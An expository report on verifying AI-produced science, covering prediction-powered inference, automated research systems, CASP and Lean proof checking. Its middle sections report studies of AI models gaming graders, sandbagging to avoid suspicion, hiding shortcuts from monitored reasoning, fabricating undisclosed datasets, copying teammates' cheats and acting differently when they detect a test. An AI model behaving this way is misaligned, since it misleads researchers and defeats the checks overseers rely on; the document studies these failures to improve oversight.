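Cells attach small chemical groups to many proteins after making them. In 2022, Bludau and colleagues asked whether these modifications occur more often in disordered regions. Experiments had covered far too few proteins, so the researchers used AlphaFold's predictions to label hundreds of thousands of residues as disordered or not. They then calculated an odds ratio, the odds that a modified residue is disordered divided by the odds for an unmodified one. A ratio of 1 means no association between modification and disorder.

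Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this approach on 10,803 of the data points, for which they also had true labels. They repeatedly revealed the true labels of a random subset and treated the rest as unknown. AlphaFold's labels alone gave a narrow interval that lay well above the true ratio. Random errors would have pulled the ratio towards 1, so AlphaFold's errors must have differed between modified and unmodified residues. The association was real but weaker than it appeared from the predictions. With the correction, 316 true labels were enough to show that the ratio was above 1, compared with 799 without the predictions.

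The saving depends on the task. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 58% fewer human labels to estimate the share of galaxies that are spiral, but 15% fewer measurements in a study of gene activity. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that, when estimating an average, the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the model's labels and the true ones. By this rule, a correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels, and a correlation of 0.3 saves about 9%.

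### Later extensions

The original method can do worse than human labels alone if the model is poor. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, PPI++, which gives the model's labels a weight between 0 and 1. In the example with 10,000 texts, the best weight is about 0.63, which changes the estimate to 23.4% and shrinks the margin from 3.1 to 2.7 points. If the model's labels contain no information, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

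However, researchers have to estimate the weight from the same small sample, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that for normally distributed data PPI++ improves on using *n* human labels alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2). The threshold is 0.1 with 102 labels and 0.5 with six. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes that the gains are often small in practice.

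Other extensions change where the predictions or the checks come from:

- Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, cover the case where no trained model exists. Researchers train one on the labelled data and use cross-validation to measure its errors.
- *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) chooses which cases to check instead of sampling them evenly, and adjusts for the unequal chances of selection. On the AlphaFold data, this saved 20% to 25% of the measurements compared with even sampling.
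- Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, limit the damage from bad synthetic data. Their test accepts a finding if the real data support it at the 5% level. It also accepts one if the real and synthetic data together do so and the real data alone support it at a looser level, such as 7%. The false-positive rate then cannot exceed 7%, however bad the synthetic data are.

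Egami and Shin combine labels from at least three imperfect labellers, such as different LLMs, instead of using human labels. They assume that the labellers' errors are independent once the analysis accounts for the true label and features of the text, such as its difficulty. This is a strong assumption because LLMs from different companies often make the same mistakes. Egami and Shin provide tests that can detect some violations, and their method did well in a trial where the assumption held only approximately.

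Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections, including design-based supervised learning, from *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023). Both greatly reduced false differences, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because uncorrected labels give confidence intervals that are too narrow. But on average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions than combining them with LLM labels and applying a correction. Researchers who can afford that many human labels may gain little from adding a mediocre model's labels.

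### Where the correction fails

The checked sample has to represent all the cases. Suppose people in the worked example check only short, clear texts, on which the model's labels are 3 points too high instead of 7. The corrected estimate will then be 27% instead of 23%. Researchers can adjust for uneven sampling if they know each text's chance of selection. Song and colleagues show that every method they tested, including using human labels alone, is biased if a text's chance of having a true label depends on the unknown answer.

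Data leakage can also spoil the correction, which will be too small if the model has learned from the checked cases. Song and colleagues showed this with house prices predicted from satellite images, where reusing the training data made the intervals too narrow. Using the 500 checked texts both to choose the best of ten prompts and to correct the result is a milder version of the same mistake.

Errors in the human labels carry over into the result because the method treats those labels as ground truth. If the people in the worked example miss one in ten positive texts, the true share is about 25.6%, not the estimated 23%. If they miss positives more often in one group than in another, their labels can distort a comparison between the groups, just as a model's labels can.

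The correction can fail for rare categories even with a random sample and perfect human labels. Suppose 0.2% of the 10,000 texts contain a threat and the model finds only half of them, giving an estimate of 0.1%. One text in 1,000 is then a missed threat, so a checked sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. In that case the model appears to make no errors, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.1%, with a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points that excludes the true figure. Using a model to help choose which cases to check does not always solve this. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which takes that approach, reports that on a dataset of rare events its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

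## Research assistants that misreport or pursue other aims

Prediction-powered inference measures a model's errors on a checked sample, so it works only if the model makes the same errors on the unchecked data. That assumption is safe for a classifier that sorts galaxies, because the images contain no clue about which galaxies an astronomer will check. It is less safe for research assistants built on LLMs, which now plan studies, write and run code, and report the results. Such an assistant may be able to work out what its users hope to find, or which parts of its work someone will score.

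### Three reasons for a wrong answer

In the antibiotic example, suppose the researchers ask an assistant to read the medical notes and report whether the new drug causes more rashes. It wrongly answers no. It may have missed the doctors' abbreviation, which is an ordinary error. Or the researchers may have mentioned that they expected the drug to be safe, and the assistant agreed with them, which is called sycophancy. Or training may have rewarded the assistant for reports that an automatic grader accepted. If the grader never compared the reports with the notes, the assistant may have learned to skip most of the reading. In that case it is misaligned, because it pursues a high score instead of what its users intend.

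A misaligned assistant is the hardest to catch, because its errors may depend on what people can check. Suppose an assistant gets 20 of 1,000 analyses wrong, and its users can check 200 of the 1,000. If the errors are unrelated to which analyses the users can check, they will find about four, and the chance of finding none is only about 1%. If the assistant takes shortcuts only in the 800 analyses they cannot check, they will find no errors and conclude that it is almost always right.

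A misaligned assistant's errors can do more damage than random ones. Suppose an assistant gets 98% of 1,000 analyses right, and 20 of the analyses decide a study's conclusions. If its errors are random, it will get 0.4 of those 20 wrong on average. A misaligned assistant with the same accuracy could get all 20 wrong. A random audit would expose this only if the assistant could not tell which outputs were in the sample and somebody could establish the right answers.

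A research assistant can misreport without wanting to deceive anyone. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, argue that a model trained to satisfy a grader is likely to go wrong where the grader is missing or flawed. With no grader, nothing keeps its behaviour in line with what its developers intended, and with a flawed one, it produces what looks correct instead of what is correct. In science, errors would then concentrate on questions for which nobody has ground truth, where a field also depends most on the assistant.

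Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* first discusses how people could evaluate research produced by AI, and only then adds the possibility that the AI is scheming against them. This order makes sense because scientists who cannot detect ordinary errors have little hope of detecting errors meant to evade their checks.

### What a sycophantic assistant's agreement is worth

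Suppose an assistant that does not know the researcher's opinion confirms 90% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. If a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, the assistant's confirmation raises that chance to 90%. If the researcher instead says they believe the hypothesis, and the assistant then agrees in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, it confirms 95% of true hypotheses and 55% of false ones. Its confirmation now raises the chance only to 63%. Its disagreement is still as strong evidence as before, because it rejects false hypotheses nine times as often as true ones (45% against 5%).

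A researcher can learn more from an assistant by asking a question without revealing a preferred answer, or by asking it in two separate conversations and stating opposite expectations. If the assistant agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence for either answer. These checks are harder when the assistant works on a whole project, because the grant proposal and draft paper usually reveal the expected result. If most researchers in a field hold the same view, a sycophantic assistant will tend to confirm it for all of them, which can look like many independent confirmations.

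It is less clear how often this happens in scientific work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner define sycophancy as deferring to a user's stated belief over the truth. Their benchmarks include factual questions, requests for feedback and personal disputes, so they are weak evidence of whether an assistant would distort a data analysis to fit a user's belief. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI research tools, that automated peer reviews can be lenient, which could result from sycophancy or from a failure to notice a paper's faults.

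### Faults in automated research systems

Automated research systems, often called AI scientists, take a description of a task and carry out a whole study, from the hypothesis to the finished paper. Kong and colleagues mention one that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They report that even the strongest LLMs fabricate results and miss hidden errors.

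Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a classification task that the underlying LLMs could not have seen in training. A hidden rule accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes, and the systems' models had to predict which. To look for data leakage, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would show that something was wrong.

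The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs, where it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset. Its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. Neither system trained its models on the test data.

Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems choose which results to report. Each system tries several versions of a study and picks one using an automatic score. The researchers took sets of five versions, ranked from best to worst on all the data, and reversed only the test scores, so that the version that did best in training had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores, as it should, would have kept choosing the same versions.

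| System | Version chosen | With original test scores | With reversed test scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training | 0% | 49% |

Both systems therefore select by test score, which Roth found to be one of the more damaging forms of leakage in ordinary datasets. An automated system will do this in every study it runs, not just in one paper as a human researcher might.

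Other choices were arbitrary or favoured easy tasks. When asked to pick four of 20 datasets, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18% of the time when it was given only the datasets' names, and 47% of the time when it was also given the best previous scores, which were higher for the easy datasets. However, when Luo and colleagues offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, they found no sign that either system reported the more flattering one on purpose.

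These faults make it harder to distinguish an assistant that makes mistakes from one that pursues another goal. Nobody designed the systems to mislead, but scoring studies partly on their test results will favour those that look good, so the errors tend to be in the same direction. Luo and colleagues suspect the made-up datasets have a similar cause, because the systems' internal feedback appears to favour quick solutions with high accuracy.

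The researchers also tested whether an LLM could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they gave it 200 projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the code and the logs of each run. Even with the code and logs, it raised a false alarm for 30% of the sound projects, so if one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. The researchers had planted some of the faults. Both the auditor and the research systems used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

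People also struggle to interpret the logs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from Arcadia Impact, an AI safety nonprofit. Each run produced a couple of hundred code changes described in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed a biased or incorrect impression of what had happened.

### Models that follow the grader

Developers train LLMs partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually a program or another model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is difficult to measure because, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking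 model acts just like one that does what its developers intend.

Researchers tested whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or of OpenAI's leadership by changing its beliefs about what each wants. They trained each of two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preference the model follows. The documents had to describe conflicting preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might reasonably assume that people want the same thing.

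Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which of the three each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

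| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early version did. Someone who tested the two versions only under that condition would have concluded that training had made o3 more honest.

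Later versions of o3 also sided more with the grader on programming style, on average across 14 tests. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. All of this evidence comes from programming, and OpenAI did not release the o3 versions in this form. Safety training might reduce the tendency or only teach the model when to hide it.

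Some models have already done things that would count as misconduct in a human scientist. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to its task. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer who looked only for implausibly good results would have missed this.

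Cheating can also spread from one AI agent to another, much as wrong labels spread between database entries. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their submissions, as a team of research agents might. When Vaid told them that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

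Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The exact rates may not apply to research tasks, where passing a test is rarely enough. But if research agents learn from flawed studies in the same way, retracting a study will not protect them as long as they can still read it.

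According to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Part of the improvement may depend on whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results are tentative, since they come from one task and a couple of days' work.

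### Written accounts of a method

The reasoning an LLM writes out before giving an answer can leave out what the model actually did, and training can make these omissions more common. Yet this reasoning can seem even better than a methods section, where readers of a scientific paper usually learn how the authors did the study.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that did not contribute to any released model, the grader could see the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose points for writing about shortcuts. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

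Of every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned 89 and did not mention 11. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the solutions suggest, there were 126 by the end, of which it mentioned 80 and did not mention 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a small improvement, although the total had increased and the number of unmentioned ones had roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

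Training penalized the model for writing about shortcuts, so it wrote about them less but kept taking them. It could have learned this without intending to hide anything.

Final reports can also be false. In runs that a grader had flagged for cheating, Fable 5.2 described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. The descriptions seemed so sound that the grader at first appeared to peralice to be wrong. Luo and colleagues' systems likewise produced papers that did not mention the datasets the systems had invented.

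An AI research assistant's account of its method, whether in its reasoning or in the finished paper, is weak evidence of what it did. Code and raw data are better evidence because someone can run the code on the data and check whether it gives the reported result. But a matching result does not show that the data are genuine.

### Whether an assistant has corrupted a field on purpose

Luo and colleagues, Højmark and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues report no case of an assistant deliberately corrupting a scientific field. The misconduct they describe involves individual tasks, mostly in tests or training. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a successful case might go unnoticed, but that possibility is not evidence that one has occurred.

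The idea that an assistant could do this is an inference from smaller findings. Experiments have shown that training can make a model side with its grader, and that models sometimes misdescribe their own work. To get from there to a corrupted field, one also has to assume that:

- a widely used assistant keeps these tendencies after safety training
- its errors favour the same conclusions for many research groups
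- scientists fail to notice for a long time

The Fable 5.2 results give some support to the first assumption. The history of enzyme databases supports the last, since wrong labels survived for years even though nothing was acting to preserve them. The second assumption is conjecture. An assistant that seeks high scores has no reason to prefer one false conclusion about a protein to another, so different groups would get the same errors from it only if the same false conclusion scored well everywhere. That could happen if graders favour results that match the published literature. The assistant would then help keep an established mistake in place without aiming to corrupt the field.

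### Alignment research done by AI

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI companies hand much of this research to their own models, the field could come to depend on those models for its findings. A misaligned assistant might also have a stake in the conclusions, which it would not have in a study of enzymes.

Chen and colleagues tested AI agents as researchers on problems where success is easy to measure. They chose ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method to reduce the failure, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved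 the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

For Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures they studied. The AI agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%. The humans were at a serious disadvantage because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck accounts for some of its lead. The researchers therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

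Of the agents' 1,601 methods, 39 were flagged as cheating. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a better score by chance. In the others, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its tests were so small that it could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all ten were, although some of the methods started from the same model, so their drops may not be independent. The agents did not have to cheat for this to happen, because anyone who searches through many methods for the highest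 score will tend to find ones that do damage the tests are too weak to detect.

Many questions in alignment research have no benchmark, and someone has to judge which work is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement in AI models with 92 pairs of research proposals on which experienced safety researchers had expressed a clear preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on other tasks, did little better than chance.

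With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The models were also scored against expert opinion, because nobody carried out the projects to see which would succeed. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with each other only about 53% of the time. The result therefore shows that models do not yet match experts' judgement, but it does not establish that their judgement is poor.

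*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a catastrophically misleading case for a new model's safety even if no AI is scheming. Such a case would combine many studies into one overall assessment. The paper's forum version explains that the studies' errors would be correlated, because the research agents share weights and training data and the studies share assumptions. As with the tumour studies, many reassuring results could then provide little more evidence than one.

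Chen and colleagues' experiment already relied heavily on one family of models. Versions of Claude proposed the methods, approved the code, and conducted and judged the final behavioural tests. Some benchmarks had fixed answers, so part of the evidence did not depend on Claude's judgement. For research questions without such answers, independent evidence would have to come from people who understand the work well enough to disagree with it.

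## Checks against experiment, unseen data and formal proof

To settle whether an AI output is right, researchers need to compare it with something that neither the model nor its developers could have seen or influenced. Structural biologists have tested their prediction methods this way since 1994, when they started a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction).

### The CASP contest

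CASP relies on structures that are not yet public. Each round has four steps:

1. Laboratories give the organizers the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures they have measured or are about to measure, and keep the structures secret.
2. The organizers send the sequences to the entrants, who submit predictions before a deadline.
3. Independent assessors score the predictions against the measured structures.
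4. The organizers publish the scores, and the laboratories release the structures.

The best-known score, GDT_TS, is an average of four percentages, like lDDT. The assessors lay a prediction over the measured structure and calculate the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. Kovalevskiy and colleagues treat a score above 90 as close to experimental quality. Predictions rarely scored that high until the 14th contest, when AlphaFold 2 did so for most of the proteins.

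Under this design, entrants do not have the answers, so they cannot train on the test structures, tune their settings on them, or pick the version with the best test score. The contest relies on the laboratories keeping the structures secret rather than on the entrants being honest.

Entrants can still choose among many predictions if they do so without seeing the answer. AFSample uses AlphaFold-Multimer to generate about 5,000 predictions per target and ranks them by the model's confidence. It came first for protein assemblies in the 15th contest, scoring 0.13 higher than AlphaFold-Multimer's default settings on a scale from 0 to 1. A biologist who runs the default settings once should therefore not expect the winner's accuracy.

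A target whose structure is kept secret may still have close relatives among the published structures used for training. A high average score is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on proteins without such relatives, unless the assessors score those separately. The targets are also a biased sample, because they include only proteins that laboratories chose to measure and succeeded in measuring. Disordered regions, where AlphaFold 3 is prone to predicting structure that does not exist, usually have no measured coordinates to compare with the predictions.

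Luck also affects who wins when many groups enter. If 100 equally good groups each predict 100 proteins, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points per protein for reasons peculiar to each group, a group's average has a standard deviation of 20/√100, or 2 points. The best of the 100 averages will typically be about 5 points above the groups' true level. Luck of that size could decide a close contest, but it cannot explain AlphaFold 2's result, which was far better than anything in earlier rounds.

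### Later data and new hospitals

Researchers without a contest can test a model on cases recorded after its training data end, as Feldman and Skolnick did with 400 proteins. But some later cases closely resemble older ones, because laboratories often measure a familiar protein again with a different molecule attached. If 70% of the later structures are like this, and a model is right about 95% of those and 60% of the rest, it will score 84.5% overall, but someone with an unfamiliar protein should expect it to be right only 60% of the time.

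A model can also fail when it is used in a new place. For example, an imaginary hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Some patients are too ill to go to the X-ray room, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine, whose images look slightly different from those taken in the room. Staff use the portable machine for 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. The model learns to use the appearance of the lungs, which differs by one standard deviation on average between patients with pneumonia and the others. It also learns to treat a portable image as evidence of pneumonia.

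At a second hospital, staff use the portable machine for half of all patients, whether or not they have pneumonia. The clue is worthless there, but the model still uses it. The table shows the AUCs, assuming that the model combines the two clues in the way that works best at the first hospital and that the clues are otherwise unrelated.

| Model uses | First hospital | Second hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
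| Lungs and type of machine | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Lungs only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Testing on held-back patients from the first hospital would not reveal the problem, because staff there used the machines in the same way for those patients. It would even lead the developers to choose the model that works worse at the second hospital. They would have to hold back all the data from some hospitals, preferably several, since staff at a single new hospital might use the machines the same way as staff at the first.

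### Experiments that AI helps interpret

An experiment is a weaker check on an AI's output if the AI helped to interpret the experiment. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe research on the nuclear pore complex, a huge assembly of proteins through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. The researchers made density maps with an electron microscope, but the resolution was 12 to 23 Å, too coarse to show individual atoms, so they fitted AlphaFold's predictions for single proteins and small groups of proteins into the maps.

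Kovalevskiy and colleagues see this as combining the strengths of both methods, because the experiment validates the prediction, which supplies the fine detail. The maps can show whether a protein has roughly the right shape and position, but they cannot validate the fine detail, since moving a side chain by 2 Å would hardly change the fit. Testing AlphaFold against the finished model would therefore partly compare AlphaFold with its own output. This could also become a problem for CASP if the laboratories that supply its targets use predictions to work out the structures.

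The problem is greater when software runs the whole experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories, which choose, carry out and analyse physical experiments themselves. King argues that science suits AI partly because "nature is honest", meaning the physical world does not try to deceive anyone. But a self-driving laboratory's conclusions also depend on the software that reads its instruments, and that software can make the same error every time.

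Suppose such a laboratory tries to make 100 new materials, of which only 30 can exist. After each attempt, software uses an X-ray pattern of the powder to classify it as the intended material or a failure. The software recognizes every success but also accepts 10% of the failures. If the laboratory tries up to five recipes per material and stops when the software reports success, each impossible material has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of being reported as made. The laboratory makes all 30 possible materials and also reports making about 29 impossible ones, so nearly half of its reported discoveries are false.

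Repeating the successful recipes would not reveal the errors, because the same powder would give the same pattern and the software would misread it again. A chemist who examined five of the 59 reported materials by another method would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one false discovery. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error" and calls for complete provenance. With a record of which conclusions came from the software, the chemist would at least know what to re-examine.

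### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians can check a result with a formal proof, which does not require a measured answer. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to confirm that each follows from earlier steps, or from the axioms of mathematics, by a fixed rule of logic. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean's users write definitions, statements and proofs as computer code, and a small part of the program called the kernel checks the proofs.

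The kernel checks every step of a proof without having to follow the overall argument, so an error is no easier to miss in a long proof than in a short one. If one step in a million-step proof is wrong, a person who checks 1,000 steps at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it, while a working kernel is certain to. The check is also the same whoever wrote the proof and whatever their motive. An AI assistant optimizing only for its score still has to produce a valid proof, unless it can change the statement or get the checker to accept an invalid proof.

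People used to take a very long time to write formal proofs. Hales reports that the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero of the function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

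No referee could have read that much. Yet the communities that develop Lean and Mathlib, its library of checked mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four tests from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): whether the formal statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the checker can be trusted.

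### What people still have to confirm

A computer can check a proof of a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it. A true misstatement would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it.

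The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to confirm because it takes two lines and uses definitions that experts had already vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement of it before the proof existed. As in CASP, the people who set the problem were not the ones who solved it.

Other statements are much harder to confirm. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. A proof checker can verify even a very long proof, but it cannot confirm that these definitions describe the intended mathematical objects. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

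People also have to check that the code proves the intended theorem and not a similar one. For the Riemann proof, they put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October 2026, and according to Buzzard's Xena post, the code for about 38 of them does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the main theorem.

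A proof also depends on its axioms. Anyone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis by adding it as an axiom, or by filling a gap with Lean's placeholder for unfinished proofs. Comparator, a tool listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, lets users specify which axioms a proof may use. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, got the same result on different computers.

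### Who checks the checker

The kernel is software and can have faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, both accepted it, but it was wrong. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that it exploited a fault in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in an older version of nanoda. Developers had already fixed nanoda, and they had a fix for Lean within an hour of the report.

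Two unrelated faults would hardly ever affect the same ordinary proof, but this proof was constructed to exploit a fault in each checker. Multiplying the two checkers' failure rates would therefore have understated the risk, because that calculation is valid only if nobody is looking for a proof that both checkers wrongly accept.

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist who works on proof assistants, was sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that the main checker had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more faults in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught them all. This shows that a second checker can help, but not how often it matters in ordinary use, because people were deliberately looking for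 those faults.

A more fundamental remedy is to prove that a checker works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent and that the software used to build and run con-leche works properly. To reduce the risk from faulty software, developers translated con-leche into another programming language, creating a checker called con-ron.

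Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Claude also found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so con-leche's check of it is not fully independent. But Lean's kernel, nanoda and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof. Sutherland's run of nanoda took 28 minutes.

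Some mathematicians worried that an AI agent might exploit a fault in Lean because that was easier than finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, con-leche's creator, Breitner (2026), reports never having seen an agent try this without being asked to. An agent that did try would now have to get an invalid proof past all these checkers at once.

### Correct theorems with unchecked explanations

Lean checks a formal proof, not the readable paper that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave a chatbot a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so, and Lean accepted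 the translation. A user who looked only at Lean's output would have concluded that the original proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI proved that solutions of these equations can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. One estimate in its paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five, so the code proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and the main theorem has been verified and does not depend on the paper being right. But an error could still spread if a mathematician used the stronger estimate in another proof, because nobody has formally checked that estimate.

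### Whether a correct answer is enough

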